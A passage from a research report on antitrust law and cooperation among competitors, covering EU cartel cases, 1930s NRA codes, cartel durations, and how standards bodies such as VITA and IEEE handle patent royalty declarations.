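A policy statement describes how agencies intend to use their discretion. It may persuade judges, but it does not bind them, and it cannot stop a private company or a state from suing.

The Cybersecurity Information Sharing Act of 2015 went further by providing that companies do not violate antitrust law when they exchange cyber threat indicators or defensive measures for cybersecurity purposes. But the act does not permit price fixing, market division or boycotts, nor does it permit exchanges of price or cost information, customer lists or plans for future competition.

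The 2015 act is also less secure than the 2014 statement, because the act has an expiry date and the statement does not. The act lapsed on October 1, 2025, but Congress revived it that November and later extended it to September 30, 2026. It protects anything companies have shared since that date only if Congress has renewed it again. The head of the Justice Department's Antitrust Division alluded to the 2014 statement in September 2026, during the debate over whether AI developers need an exemption.

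### Three European forums that became cartels

The European Commission, which enforces the EU's competition law, has fined companies in three cases where rivals had a technical or environmental reason to meet. In each case one company reported the others and paid no fine.

| Case | Period | Who paid | Total fines | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Laundry detergents (2011) | 2002–2005 | Procter & Gamble and Unilever | €315.2 million | Henkel |
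| Car emissions cleaning (2021) | 2009–2014 | Volkswagen group and BMW | €875.2 million | Daimler |
| End-of-life vehicles (2025) | 2002–2017 | 15 carmakers and their trade association | About €458 million | Mercedes-Benz |

The detergent makers had joined their European trade association's program to reduce the environmental impact of washing powder. Concentrated powder in smaller packs needs less material and less transport. But the change unsettled the market, since any of the companies might have used it to cut prices and win customers. The three agreed not to lower their prices when they made packs smaller or lighter, and they cut back on promotions together. Toward the end they agreed on a direct price increase. The Commission did not object to the environmental program, and found that the companies could have carried it out without coordinating prices.

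The emissions case involved no agreement on price. The German carmakers held regular technical meetings about a system that injects AdBlue, a urea solution, into diesel exhaust to remove nitrogen oxides. A bigger tank lets a car use more AdBlue between refills, and so clean its exhaust more thoroughly. The companies agreed on tank sizes and the distance a car should travel between refills, and they shared an understanding of average AdBlue use. Each could then be confident that the others would not try to clean exhaust better than the law required, although the technology allowed it.

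This was the first time the Commission had punished a cartel solely for restricting technical development, so it reduced the fines by 20%. It also wrote to the companies to explain which parts of their cooperation were lawful, including the standard design for the AdBlue filler neck and the joint development of dosing software. The companies could therefore agree on a common filler neck, which lets every driver use every pump, but not on a common tank size, which removed a reason to build a cleaner car. Schinkel and Spiegel's model predicts this loss of incentive when firms agree on sustainability.

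The recycling case most directly challenges the claim that rivals seldom agree on cost. An EU directive of 2000 entitled a car's last owner to hand it in for scrapping free of charge, and made manufacturers bear all or a significant part of any cost. The carmakers agreed not to pay the dismantling companies, arguing that dismantlers could make enough money from the scrap. They called this the "Zero-Treatment-Cost" strategy. They also told one another about their individual arrangements with dismantlers. Their trade association, the European Automobile Manufacturers' Association, organized many of the meetings, and the Commission fined it €500,000. The British competition authority imposed separate fines of more than £77 million over similar conduct.

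The carmakers also agreed not to advertise how much of an old car could be recycled or how much recycled material went into a new one. No company could then win environmentally minded customers by doing better than the legal minimum.

So a large group of competitors, meeting through a trade association, kept to an agreement about cost for 15 years. Conditions favored the agreement because every member saved money by keeping it, and a company that broke it by paying dismantlers would have gained little, unless it hoped to advertise the payments. If the members had instead promised to spend more, each would have saved money by breaking the promise.

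### Europe's conditions for sustainability standards

The Commission's 2023 guidelines on cooperation between competitors try to separate useful environmental standards from cases like these. An agreement on a sustainability standard is unlikely to break the law if it meets six conditions:

1. The process is transparent, and any interested competitor can take part.
2. Companies that don't want to take part have no obligation to comply.
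3. Participants may bind themselves to a minimum, but each stays free to adopt a higher standard.
4. Participants exchange no commercially sensitive information beyond what the standard needs.
5. Outsiders have effective access to the outcome on equal terms.
6. Either the standard does not significantly raise prices or reduce quality, or the participants' combined share of each affected market is no more than 20%.

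The third condition would have ruled out the understanding about AdBlue tanks. An industry with a few large companies may find the sixth hardest to meet, because a standard that costs money will often raise prices, and the leading companies together will usually have far more than 20% of the market.

Companies whose agreement fails the test can still argue that its benefits outweigh the harm. Under the guidelines, environmental benefits can count if the buyers who bear the cost receive a fair share of them. The American engineers had no such defense. But the guidelines do not let competitors that adopt a more expensive standard agree on how to pass the extra cost on to their customers, a limit that German food agreements have tested.

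### Where the line runs

Whether an agreement leaves each company free to offer customers a better deal is a better guide to its lawfulness under these rulings and statutes than whether its terms are technical or commercial. Tank size is a technical specification, yet the fines for agreeing on it were almost three times those for fixing the price of washing powder. A minimum standard usually preserves the freedom to offer a better deal, but a ceiling on quality, an agreed delay or a ban on quoting prices removes it, whatever the document is called.

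Courts also consider how a forum reaches and enforces its rules. The steel companies lost because they had rigged the vote, so the Supreme Court did not have to decide whether plastic conduit was safe. Punishing outsiders is also risky. Pitofsky described a guild of dress designers that boycotted shops selling copies of its members' designs. The Supreme Court condemned the boycott, and Pitofsky thought it would probably do so again.

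Ordinary technical codes are nevertheless fairly safe legally. Only a few of the many voluntary standards in the United States have led to famous cases. Pitofsky reported that companies that sue after an association denies them certification almost always lose, especially if they can still sell without it. He also saw virtually no risk when companies announce general guidelines without promising to follow them. Enforcing a code brings closer scrutiny, though he did not think associations should give up enforcement. But the codes with the least legal risk are also the easiest for free riders to ignore.

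The law is much less clear about a promise to spend at least a given amount on safety, and a careful lawyer would probably advise against it. Such a promise does not fix a price or stop anyone from doing more, but it would limit competition on cost, and members might have to show one another their budgets to prove that they had kept it. In the United States, they also could not defend it simply by arguing that it would prevent accidents.

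But none of these cases involved such a promise. The companies that broke the law did so to charge more, spend less, delay an expense or keep out a competitor. Nobody appears to have made the costlier kind of promise, which may be because companies feared prosecution or because they had no interest in making one.

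## What happened when price agreements were lawful or made in secret

For almost two years in the 1930s, American companies could agree on prices without fear of prosecution. Congress passed the National Industrial Recovery Act in June 1933, and each industry then wrote a "code of fair competition" that was exempt from antitrust law. The Supreme Court struck the act down in May 1935. If the legal explanation is right, the codes should have contained many lasting price and cost terms. They did contain many such terms, but within a year many companies were ignoring them.

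### What the codes contained

The act was mainly meant to help companies coordinate prices, according to Phenomenal World's *The First New Deal* (2024), because its supporters thought that selling below cost was making the Depression worse. Taylor and Klein (2008), in *An Anatomy of a Cartel*, count 765 codes and supplements. The government received more than 700 applications in the first six weeks and could not check every clause, so the early codes are a fair guide to what companies wanted.

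| Kind of promise | Example from the codes |
|---|---|
| Price term | No maker of fishing tackle may sell below its "reasonable cost of production and distribution" |
| Output term | No steel company may start building a new blast furnace |
| Information sharing | In more than 400 codes, members file their prices and give notice before changing them |
| Technical code | Handkerchief makers may not describe a whipped edge as a hand-rolled hem |
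| Cost term | Every code raises wages, in most cases to at least 40 cents an hour |

Once the president signed a code, it was law for the whole industry, so the codes were not voluntary in the usual sense. The government also insisted on the wage clauses because it believed better-paid workers would buy more, and companies accepted them in return for being allowed to collude.

### Whose cost?

Many codes banned selling below cost and prescribed an accounting method for calculating it. The calculation was difficult because the cost per unit depends on output. Suppose a macaroni factory has fixed expenses of $1,000 a month and spends 4 cents a pound on flour and labor (invented figures). If it makes 50,000 pounds a month, its full cost is 6 cents a pound. If orders fall to 20,000 pounds, its full cost rises to 9 cents, although nothing else has changed. A minimum price based on full cost would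 therefore rise when demand fell. The code could assume a normal level of output instead, but members would then have to agree on that level.

The bigger difficulty was that members' costs differed. Suppose a large factory can make macaroni for 6 cents and a small one for 9. If each factory's minimum price is its own cost, the large one can charge 7 cents and take the small one's customers. If the minimum is 9 cents for everyone, the large factory gives up the advantage it paid for when it bought better machinery. The safety example had the same problem of unequal costs, but there the members were agreeing on a safety budget instead of a price.

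In *Failed Cooperation in Heterogeneous Industries Under the National Recovery Administration*, Alexander (1997) concluded that cost differences were a major reason compliance broke down. In her account, officials let majorities of small, high-cost companies impose codes on their whole industries. These companies chose terms that suited them because they expected the government to make the low-cost companies obey. When it didn't, the low-cost companies went back to competing on price.

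Alexander supported this with a study of the macaroni industry, a formal model and census data. The census test estimated how much costs varied within an industry from the change in the size of its factories between 1929 and 1933. Industries with more variation had smaller gains in profit from 1933 to 1935. This measure of cost variation is indirect, and Alexander called the test very rough. In the macaroni industry, G. G. Hoskins, who headed the industry's code, spent 1934 pleading with the government to prosecute large companies for breaking the price rules, while officials disagreed among themselves about whether the rules were legal. By January 1935 he was reporting that members no longer believed the code could be enforced.

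### The compliance crisis

Breaking a code could bring a $500 fine or six months in prison, and each day counted as a new offense. But the National Recovery Administration (NRA), the agency in charge, relied less on these penalties than on a badge called the Blue Eagle, which companies that followed their codes could display. The government urged the public to boycott companies without it.

Taylor and Klein describe a company's choice with a simple inequality. Let G be the extra profit from undercutting the agreed price and W the saving from not paying the code's wages. Let B be the business a company would lose along with its Blue Eagle, F the cost of the legal penalties, and p and q the company's estimates of the chance of suffering each. It complies if

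pB + qF ≥ G + W.

Suppose G is 300, W is 100, B is 1,000 and F is 500 (invented figures again). A company that estimates p at 40% and q at 10% expects cheating to cost it 450, which is more than the 400 it would gain, so it complies. If it later learns that the true chances are closer to 10% and 2%, the expected cost drops to 110 and it cheats.

The NRA's local offices had handled 155,102 complaints by the time the act ended, but only 564 cases, about one in 275, had reached the courts. The agency's lawyers were slow to sue, partly because they feared that judges would find the act unconstitutional. According to the executive who ran the lumber code, it worked for many months mainly because companies feared punishment. Then a few companies broke it openly and weren't punished, their neighbors followed, and by June 1934 the code was practically dead.

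Taylor and Klein measured how much companies valued the Blue Eagle by checking for it in 200 newspaper advertisements a week. The emblem appeared in as many as 44% of them in the fall of 1933, about 22% by January 1934 and about 5% a year later. Complaints about broken trade rules were more frequent when the emblem was rarer (a correlation of −0.61). In the 30 industries with wage data, hourly earnings also grew faster in months when the emblem was more common. Taylor and Klein acknowledge that companies may have dropped the emblem because the codes were failing, rather than the reverse.

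Whichever came first, the antitrust exemption was the same in June 1934 as it had been the previous fall, so it cannot explain why compliance fell. This is strong evidence for the incentive explanation, but two features of the codes made them easier to break than an ordinary price agreement. The wage clauses gave companies an additional reason to cheat. Also, companies usually defend a price agreement by cutting their own prices to punish a cheat, but doing so broke the code and could lose a company its Blue Eagle. Lawful price agreements are therefore probably less fragile than the crisis suggests.

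### Where the codes held

According to Taylor and Klein, the economist Matthew Krepps found that profit margins rose much more in industries whose codes required members to file their prices than in other industries. Filed prices are easier to check than claims about cost.

Cement is the best-documented case of a price agreement that worked. *Cementing the case for collusion under the National Recovery Administration* (Chicu, Vickers and Ziebarth, 2013) uses data on individual plants for 1929, 1931, 1933 and 1935. Cement is heavy and expensive to transport, so a plant's main competitor is usually its nearest neighbor. If the two compete, a plant can charge only slightly less than its neighbor would need to charge to serve the same customer, so it can raise its price when the neighbor's costs rise. If they collude, both follow the agreed price, and the neighbor's costs no longer affect what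 the plant charges.

The data fit this pattern. Before the act, a plant charged more when its nearest neighbor had higher costs. Afterward, this relationship disappeared. The test shows that competition weakened, but not how much more buyers paid. Because there are no data for 1934, it also can't show whether cement makers wavered during the compliance crisis.

Cement makers may not have needed much help from the government. Chicu and Ziebarth (2013), in *Multi-market contact and competition*, found that Depression-era cement companies charged higher prices when they faced the same rivals in several markets. A company that undercuts an agreed price in one market can then expect retaliation in the others. In such an industry, removing the legal risk might be enough for a price agreement to work.

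### Sugar refiners who agreed on everything except the price

American sugar refiners had already found a way to weaken competition without fixing a price. In the 1920s they faced falling demand and had far more capacity than they needed. Refiners in a similar position fifty years earlier had merged, but antitrust law now ruled that out, so at the end of 1927 they formed a trade association, the Sugar Institute.

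*Rules, Communication, and Collusion* (Genesove and Mullin, 2001) draws on detailed notes of the Sugar Institute's weekly meetings. The institute raised prices without fixing either prices or output. It made refiners do business in the same way, so that a price cut would be easy to recognize. Each refiner announced its price publicly and was supposed to charge every customer that price. The rules banned quantity discounts and secret concessions, and they restricted favors to buyers, such as those involving storage and freight.

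Suppose a refiner announces a price of $5.00 per hundred pounds but gives a large grocer free storage worth 10 cents. Under the rules, the free storage is itself a violation, so nobody has to work out whether it is a normal service or a hidden discount, or what the grocer really paid. The refiner could still lower its price openly, but only for all its customers, and its rivals would know at once. The rules thus blocked secret discounts to a few large buyers, which Stigler considered the most tempting way to cheat.

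The rules could not cover every case, so the refiners used their meetings to interpret and amend them. A refiner planning something unusual could explain it first to avoid being suspected of cheating. The refiners also used the meetings to investigate accusations. Some refiners cheated, but the others usually responded with small matching concessions or by renegotiating the rule, much as the more patient student groups did in Fonseca and Normann's experiment.

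A Supreme Court ruling against the institute ended this arrangement in 1936. The Court objected less to the public announcement of prices than to the refiners' agreement to stick to the prices they had announced. The institute's rules on storage and freight are another example of price terms that a count based on wording would miss.

### Airline fares and baggage tags

The International Air Transport Association (IATA), which airlines founded in 1945, set technical standards and international fares at the same time. Its standards for tickets, baggage tags and airport codes let a passenger buy one ticket for a journey on several airlines. A 1946 treaty between Britain and the United States gave IATA's traffic conferences the task of setting fares, subject to both governments' approval, and many later treaties copied it. American regulators also exempted the conferences from antitrust law.

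Fares required a unanimous vote, so any airline could block a price it thought too low. With fares fixed, airlines competed on comfort, and the conferences had to regulate that too. In 1958 the airlines flying the Atlantic agreed to serve only sandwiches in their new economy class, then argued about how elaborate the sandwiches could be.

Price competition returned outside the agreed fares. Some airlines quietly sold discounted tickets through agents, and passengers moved to charter flights, which the conference fares did not cover. American regulators challenged the exemption in 1978, and the next year IATA made fare-setting optional for its members. In 2007 the European Union and the United States ended the exemption for flights between them. By then the conferences mattered mainly for tickets that combined several airlines.

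The technical standards are still in use, and airlines follow them because a bag with a nonstandard tag may not reach its destination. The fare agreements also lasted for decades, but they depended on government support as well as an exemption. Governments approved the fares and protected the conferences from new competitors by deciding, through treaties, which airlines could fly each route.

### Lawful concrete cartels in Japan

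Japanese law offers a cleaner test, because it lets small companies fix prices together but doesn't enforce their agreements. *The Impact of Cartels on Productivity* (Imahie, Nishida and colleagues, 2026) studies producers of ready-mixed concrete in 34 local markets on the island of Hokkaido. The producers in each market can form a cooperative that sets a common price and divides up the orders.

Between 1993 and 2004, the average market had a working cartel 83% of the time, judging by the cooperatives' own reports. Many of these cartels never broke down during the period, and others broke down but recovered. The Sapporo cartel, for instance, worked until 1998, failed for five years and was working again in 2004. Cartels were more likely to collapse when demand was about to fall.

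The conditions for collusion were unusually good. Concrete is a standardized product that builders must use within 90 minutes of production, so distant plants can't compete. The average market had eight plants, and most plants had a single mixer of the same size, which suggests their costs were similar. The cooperatives often installed equipment to count each plant's shipments. They could not impose formal penalties, so they usually dealt with cheating by negotiation.

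The agreements also seem to have made their members less efficient. Plants' productivity rose by 14% to 19% after a cartel collapsed, and it rose most at the plants that had been least productive. Adjusting for how fully plants used their capacity lowers the estimate to between 6% and 10%.

### How long cartels last

Levenstein and Suslow's *What Determines Cartel Success?* (2006) compared studies of lawful and unlawful cartels. Their *Breaking Up Is Hard to Do* (2010) examined 81 international cartels that American or European authorities had caught since 1990.

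| Cartels studied | Legal status | Average duration in years |
|---|---|---|
| American export associations, 1918–1965 | Exempt | 5.3 (median) |
| Japanese export cartels, 1967–1972 | Lawful, with state support | 10 |
| International cartels, 1920–1939 | Mostly lawful outside the United States | 8.3, or 3.7 without those that the Second World War cut short |
| Cartels prosecuted in the United States, 1950–1969 | Illegal | 7.5 |
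| Cartels prosecuted in the United States, 1955–1997 | Illegal | 5.4 |
| International cartels caught since 1990 | Illegal | 8.1 |

The law does not seem to have been the main cause of collapse, since the Japanese export cartels were the only exempt cartels that clearly lasted much longer than illegal ones, and they had the government's active support. The exempt American associations lasted no longer than the American cartels that ended up in court.

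Average durations can mislead because many cartels fail within a year, while others last between five and ten years and a few survive for decades. Historians also tend to write about the more interesting cases. In the 19 industries for which Levenstein and Suslow used case studies, the mean duration was 14 years but the median was six.

The figures for illegal cartels cover only those the authorities caught. A cartel that falls apart after three months will probably go unnoticed, so these samples probably overstate how long a typical attempt lasts. Stigler's warning about undiscovered cartels also applies, since nobody knows whether those last longer. The lawful samples have a different weakness, because an agreement can survive on paper after members have stopped following it. Levenstein and Suslow suspected that some of the American export associations weren't fixing prices at all.

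### What ends them

Secret cheating, which Stigler expected to destroy cartels, did so only occasionally in Levenstein and Suslow's survey. More often, cartels collapsed because their high prices attracted outside competitors or because members failed to agree on new terms when conditions changed.

Antitrust authorities ended almost 80% of the 81 cartels in the later study. This share is high partly because every cartel in the sample had been caught. About a sixth collapsed before the authorities intervened, and cheating was the main cause in only six cases. Vitamin B6 producers gave up their cartel after Chinese companies increased their share of the world market from 3% to 48% in two years.

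Some cartels had already failed by the time the authorities ended them. Companies that report a cartel can escape or reduce their punishment, so they have a reason to report cartels that no longer make money. The chemical company Rhône-Poulenc, already in trouble over vitamins, told the authorities about a cartel in the feed additive methionine. That cartel no longer had much effect on prices because Monsanto, a large producer, refused to join. Rhône-Poulenc did not report a cartel in another chemical, methylglucamine, whose two members controlled the entire world market.

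A third of the 81 cartels had a scheme for compensating members whose sales differed from their agreed share, and these cartels were significantly less likely to break up. Cartels that retaliated against cheats were more likely to break up, perhaps because they had more cheating to deal with. Many cartels exchanged figures on prices and sales, but they rarely shared their costs. Fear of the law is unlikely to be the reason, since these companies were already breaking it.

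### Law or incentives?

The law is probably the main reason companies do not make open price agreements. When governments permitted these agreements, companies quickly made many of them, and in Hokkaido they kept them going most of the time. The lack of a price agreement in a forum today is therefore weak evidence that its members could not reach one.

Incentives explain which agreements last better than legality does. American companies abandoned their codes while the exemption was still in force, and exempt cartels have not clearly outlived illegal ones. The agreements that lasted usually covered conduct that rivals could observe, in industries that were hard to enter. It also helped when companies had similar costs. The law still mattered, since it ended the Sugar Institute and many modern cartels that might have continued.

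There is less evidence on promises to spend money, and it is less encouraging. The NRA's wage clauses are the only clear example here, and they existed because the government demanded them. Companies had little reason to keep paying the higher wages once they stopped expecting punishment. A price agreement can raise its members' profits as soon as they all comply, whereas a promise to spend more on safety reduces profits at first. An antitrust exemption would make such a promise lawful, but the members would still need a reason to keep it.

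## Standards bodies: agreement on specifications, silence on royalties

Standards bodies allow a comparison of technical and price terms within the same group of companies. A committee may settle thousands of details about how two devices exchange data but leave almost entirely open what its members will charge for the patents needed to build the devices. Many of these specifications last partly because adopting them is a coordination game, in which each company benefits from making the same choice as the others.

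### How a committee reaches consensus

The Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF) writes many of the standards that run the internet. Anyone can submit a draft, which a working group then debates by email and at three meetings a year while the authors revise it. A draft expires after six months without revision. The group's chair decides when there is "rough consensus", which requires support from well over 51% of active participants but not from all of them. A steering group then invites comments from the whole IETF before it publishes the document.

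Other bodies decide by vote. At VITA, a trade association for makers and users of rugged computer components, 75% of the members of its standards arm must vote on a draft, and 75% of those votes must be in favor. Both systems let a determined minority delay a standard.

### What a promise to license settles

A standard-essential patent is one that a company cannot avoid infringing if its product follows the standard. Such a patent can become much more valuable once a committee adopts the standard.

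Suppose a committee is choosing between a patented circuit and a free one, and the patented circuit would save manufacturers $1 per device. Before the choice, the patent holder cannot charge more than $1, because at a higher price manufacturers would prefer the free circuit. Once they have built factories around the patented circuit, switching would cost them another $4 per device, so the patent holder can charge up to $5. Charging the extra $4, which comes from the committee's decision and not from the invention, is called hold-up.

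To prevent hold-up, many standards bodies ask patent holders to promise licenses on "fair, reasonable and non-discriminatory" (FRAND) terms. A company that makes this promise must license its patent to everyone who follows the standard, without discriminating among them. But the promise doesn't specify a royalty. Contreras (2011) pointed out in *An Empirical Study of the Effects of Ex Ante Licensing Disclosure Policies* that there is no generally accepted way to measure whether a royalty is reasonable. In the example, the patent holder might consider $5 reasonable, while the manufacturers might consider $1 reasonable. Nokia and Qualcomm went to court over what the promise required, as did Microsoft and Motorola.

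A few bodies do fix the price. The World Wide Web Consortium requires participants to license their essential patents free of charge, with rare exceptions. Setting the royalty at zero means nobody has to work out what each patent is worth. This probably suits companies that earn their money from products that use the web, and would be much less attractive to a company that depends on royalties.

### When a technical choice is worth money

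Committees can also have difficulty with purely technical questions. In the early 1990s the IETF was largely a community of academic and government researchers, but the private sector's share of participants rose from about half in 1993 to more than 80% by 2001. Microsoft and AOL, for instance, sent rival proposals to an instant messaging group while competing for the same market. *Standard Setting Committees* (Simcoe 2012) linked the IETF's slower output between 1993 and 2003 to conflicts of this kind. The figures below come from a 2010 draft of the study.

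Simcoe measured commercial stakes with a "suit-to-beard" ratio, the percentage of email domains on a working group's mailing list that ended in .com or .net during the year before a proposal arrived. Groups with a higher ratio took longer to agree on standards. This correlation alone is weak evidence that commercial stakes cause delay, because commercially valuable technology may also be more complicated.

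The IETF also publishes some documents without endorsing them, and these served as a comparison. They describe experiments or give background information, and they go through the same review as standards, often in the same working group. But nobody has to comply with them, so companies have little reason to fight over them. If complexity or a slow chair were causing the delays, the unendorsed documents should have slowed down too.

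Simcoe compared 773 standards with 393 unendorsed documents and found that each additional percentage point of commercial participation added 7.8 days to the time a standard took, relative to an unendorsed document. Commercial participation in the working groups rose by about 30 points over the period, which implies a delay of almost eight months, when the average standard took 774 days.

The size of the effect is uncertain. The estimate fell to 5.4 days per point when Simcoe compared only documents from the same working group, and rose to 12.3 days when he allowed for the possibility that authors had moved controversial proposals to the unendorsed track. A 30-point increase could therefore mean a delay of five months to a year. The delays were concentrated in newer areas, such as applications, where companies had their own products to protect, and were smaller in older areas such as routing.

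Royalties may not have been the main reason standards took extra time. Simcoe also estimated how many relevant patents the companies in each group held, and the number made no clear difference to the extra time, although the measure was rough. A company can gain from a standard in other ways, such as avoiding a redesign or getting its product to market first.

Proposals with academic or nonprofit authors were delayed about five months longer, which Simcoe attributes to these authors having less to trade. A large company can offer a rival a patent license, or its support in another committee, in return for a vote. Where no such deals are possible, bargaining becomes a war of attrition in which each side waits for the other to give up, according to Farrell and Simcoe in *Choosing the Rules for Consensus Standardization*. The two phone makers that had each built a factory for a different connector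 faced this problem. Farrell and Simcoe found that choosing a proposal at random can sometimes produce a better result than waiting, and that letting a neutral party break the deadlock can help.

The IETF's members still agreed on more than a thousand standards in those years. Money made technical agreement slower, but usually didn't prevent it.

### VITA's rule on maximum royalties

VITA's members make and use computer components for equipment such as radar and medical scanners. In two cases, members that had promised reasonable terms demanded much higher royalties than others expected. VITA persuaded them to give up their claims by finding evidence that the patents were invalid, but this was expensive and delayed the standards. In a third case, a patent owner's terms made a standard commercially unusable.

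VITA's managers responded with a new rule, described in the U.S. Department of Justice's *Response To VMEbus International Trade Association (VITA)'s Request For Business Review Letter* (2006). Everyone in a working group must disclose the essential patents they know their company holds. They must also declare the highest royalty the company will charge, in dollars or as a percentage of the product's price, and the most restrictive other terms it will require. A member that proposes a standard must make its declaration before the working group forms, and everyone in the group must do so within 60 days of its formation, while the group can still choose a different technology. A company may later lower its maximum royalty but not raise it. If it fails to declare a patent it knew about, it must license that patent for free.

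Members may consider the declared royalties when they choose a technology, but they may not discuss or negotiate them at meetings. The forum therefore has no say in the price limit that it requires each company to name.

The department said it had no present intention of challenging the rule, which it expected to increase competition. In the circuit example, the patent holder would have to name its maximum while the free circuit was still an option, so it would have reason to stay below $1. Buyers would still negotiate their own licenses. The department warned that it would prosecute patent holders who coordinated their declarations, but added in a footnote that even joint negotiation of license terms would probably fall under the rule of reason, not the per se rule.

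VITA adopted the rule in January 2007 by 35 votes to 2, with 12 abstentions. Motorola voted against it, left the association and tried unsuccessfully to stop the American National Standards Institute from renewing VITA's accreditation.

Critics had predicted that such rules would slow standards down and drive members away. Contreras checked these predictions against records from VITA, the IETF and the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers (IEEE), which sets the Wi-Fi and Ethernet standards.

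| Body | Average days to approve a standard, 2003–2006 | Average days, 2007–2010 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| VITA | 979 | 1,298 | +33% |
| IEEE | 1,525 | 1,498 | −2% |
| IETF | 786 | 935 | +19% |

VITA's standards took longer to approve after the rule, but Contreras did not think the rule was responsible, because the IETF had also slowed down without such a rule and VITA's approval times rose less steeply from year to year after 2007 than before. His argument is reasonable but not conclusive, since VITA's increase was larger than the IETF's. VITA also approves so few standards that its yearly average ranged from 379 to 1,542 days. Companies had started work on most of the standards approved after 2007 before the rule existed, so the approval times are weak evidence of its full effect.

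The evidence on membership is clearer. VITA lost 16 members in 2007 and gained eight, but it lost about 14 in an average year. At least four of the 16 later came back, and VITA's executive director attributed only Motorola's departure to the rule. In 2010 VITA gained a net 21 members. Companies proposed an average of 10.3 new standards a year after the rule, compared with 11.0 before.

Contreras also surveyed the 88 people then working on VITA standards, and 47 replied. Of those who answered the question, 93% said royalty information was important to them in deciding whether to approve a standard. Thirteen respondents had seen at least one royalty they considered too high, but only one explicitly reported trying to negotiate it down. No company had lowered a declared royalty by 2011. These results are a fairly weak test of the rule, because Contreras could not survey members who had left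 in protest and VITA received only seven patent disclosures in four years.

### IEEE's changing policy

An IEEE working group had considered a price long before VITA's rule. In 1994 National Semiconductor offered to license a patented technology for a flat fee of $1,000 to anyone who used it in the planned Fast Ethernet standard. The working group compared the alternatives and chose National's technology. A later owner of the patents did not want to honor the offer, and the dispute went to the FTC.

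IEEE's rules had allowed such offers, but IEEE removed that provision by 1996 and by 2005 prohibited participants from discussing what a patent license would cost. Members became frustrated at having to choose between technologies without knowing their prices. In 2005 some proposed a mandatory declaration of maximum royalties, similar to VITA's later rule. After hundreds of written comments and long conference calls, IEEE made the declaration optional. The Justice Department issued a favorable business review letter in April 2007.

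Few companies took up the option. Contreras counted the patent disclosures that each body received from 2007 to 2010.

| Body | Policy on declaring license terms | Patent disclosures | Disclosures with license terms | Disclosures with a royalty above zero |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VITA | Required | 7 | 7 | 6 |
| IEEE | Optional | 349 | 39 | 2 |
| IETF | No formal policy, but allowed | 481 | 366 | 0 |

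A bare promise of FRAND terms does not count as a license term here. One of the two royalty declarations IEEE received came from the company in the Fast Ethernet dispute, after the FTC's decision. Companies were much more willing to announce that they would charge nothing, and the IETF received 283 such promises.

In 2015 IEEE instead explained what "reasonable" meant. Its new policy called for considering the value of the smallest saleable part that uses the patent. IEEE also told patent holders not to seek court orders blocking sales unless a manufacturer refused to take part in a court case or to comply with the result after a first appeal, according to Comparative Patent Remedies' *IEEE Amends Its Patent Policy, Effective January 1* (2022). Licenses obtained by threatening such an order no longer counted as evidence of a reasonable royalty.

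None of this fixed a royalty, but it could greatly change the amount owed. If a Wi-Fi chip costs $3 and the laptop containing it costs $600 (invented prices), a 1% royalty is 3 cents when calculated on the chip and $6 when calculated on the laptop. The choice of accounting method similarly affected minimum prices under the NRA codes.

The Justice Department said in February 2015 that it could not conclude IEEE's patent policy was likely to harm competition, as Mondaq reported. It added that the government does not dictate patent policy to private standards bodies, according to Essential Patent Blog's *U.S. Dept. of Justice issues business review letter giving green light* (2015). In September 2020, under a different administration, the department complained in a supplementary letter that people had wrongly cited the 2015 letter as an endorsement, and said the policy favored companies that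 use patents over those that own them. In April 2021, under another new administration, the department reclassified the 2020 letter as advocacy, apparently restoring its earlier position. IEEE's policy stayed the same during these changes. A business review letter is therefore a weak foundation for a long-term agreement, because it states only the department's current intentions.

IEEE revised the policy again in September 2022, effective January 2023. The value of the smallest saleable part became one of several optional considerations. According to IPWatchdog (2022), the most important change was that licenses obtained under threat of a court order could again count as evidence. Patent holders still may not seek such orders against a manufacturer that is willing to negotiate in good faith. Comparative Patent Remedies described the revision as a partial retreat. Competition Policy International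 (2023) published a critic's view that the changes were minor in substance but made the policy less certain.

Under IEEE SA's *Standards Board Bylaws*, as of August 2026, a patent holder may still name a maximum royalty "at its sole option". IEEE takes no responsibility for deciding whether any license terms are reasonable.

### Why companies stay silent on price

Fear of antitrust liability played a part. The Justice Department wrote to VITA that many standards bodies banned all discussion of license terms after two Supreme Court cases. One was the steel conduit case. In the other, members of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers had falsely told customers that a competitor's boiler device did not meet the society's safety code. Neither case was about royalties, so the bans went well beyond what the rulings required. *Laws, Cases and Regulations*, a guide for standards bodies, describes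 federal action against them as "extremely rare", though their caution may be part of the reason.

The law has also blocked at least one plan for a joint price. In 2006 a group at the European Telecommunications Standards Institute (ETSI) proposed setting a total royalty for each standard in advance and dividing it among the patent holders. The European Commission objected that this could prevent patent holders from competing on price, and ETSI dropped the idea.

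But the law doesn't explain why companies rarely name their own maximum royalty where they are free to do so. ETSI adopted a voluntary system for declaring maximum royalties in 2007, and by June 2011 it appeared to have received no declarations. IEEE's members had a favorable letter from the Justice Department and made two declarations. Some legal risk remained, since the letter was not binding and the statute that protects standards bodies does not protect their members. VITA's members faced the same risk but declared their royalties because VITA's rule required it.

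Resistance from patent holders explains this pattern better. A company that can charge $5 after a standard is adopted won't want to promise $1 beforehand, unless it fears that the committee will otherwise choose something else. At VITA, the patent holders that objected lacked the votes to stop the rule. Many of VITA's members made or used equipment built to its standards, so they had reason to want low royalties. Patents were not unusually rare there, since disclosures covered a similar share of standards at VITA, IEEE and the IETF. At IEEE, a mandatory rule became optional before it was adopted.

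Patent holders also have power beyond their votes. IEEE does not require participants to promise a license, according to Intellectual Property Watch's *IEEE Patent Policy Changes Seek To Put Brakes On Surging Litigation* (2016). A company that leaves a forum, as Motorola did, is not bound by its future rules but keeps its patents. A body that needs an important company's technology therefore has to be careful about what it demands. VITA could do without Motorola, but a mobile phone standard might fail if a major patent holder left.

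Standards bodies may also stay silent on royalties because nobody knows what a patent is worth until products are on sale. Next Generation Mobile Networks, a consortium of mobile network operators, ran into a similar problem when its members told a trusted third party what royalties they would charge. The third party reported only the combined figures, which by one account added up to 130% of the equipment's selling price. The reports ran to hundreds of pages, and some readers found the royalty structures too complicated to compare.

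Uncertainty about a patent's value makes it hard to agree on a price, but it is a weaker excuse for refusing to name a maximum. A company can name a high maximum and lower it later, as VITA's rule allows. Six of the seven disclosures at VITA included a royalty above zero, and National Semiconductor named its $1,000 fee before Fast Ethernet was a standard.

VITA therefore shows that a voluntary forum can consider price in its work without setting a joint price, at least when most members would rather know the royalty than keep it secret. Ten years later, Ray Alderman, the executive director who devised the rule, told an economist at the consulting firm CRA that he considered it a success for VITA but that no other standards body was likely to adopt one like it.

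## Do agreed safety and environmental codes change what companies do?

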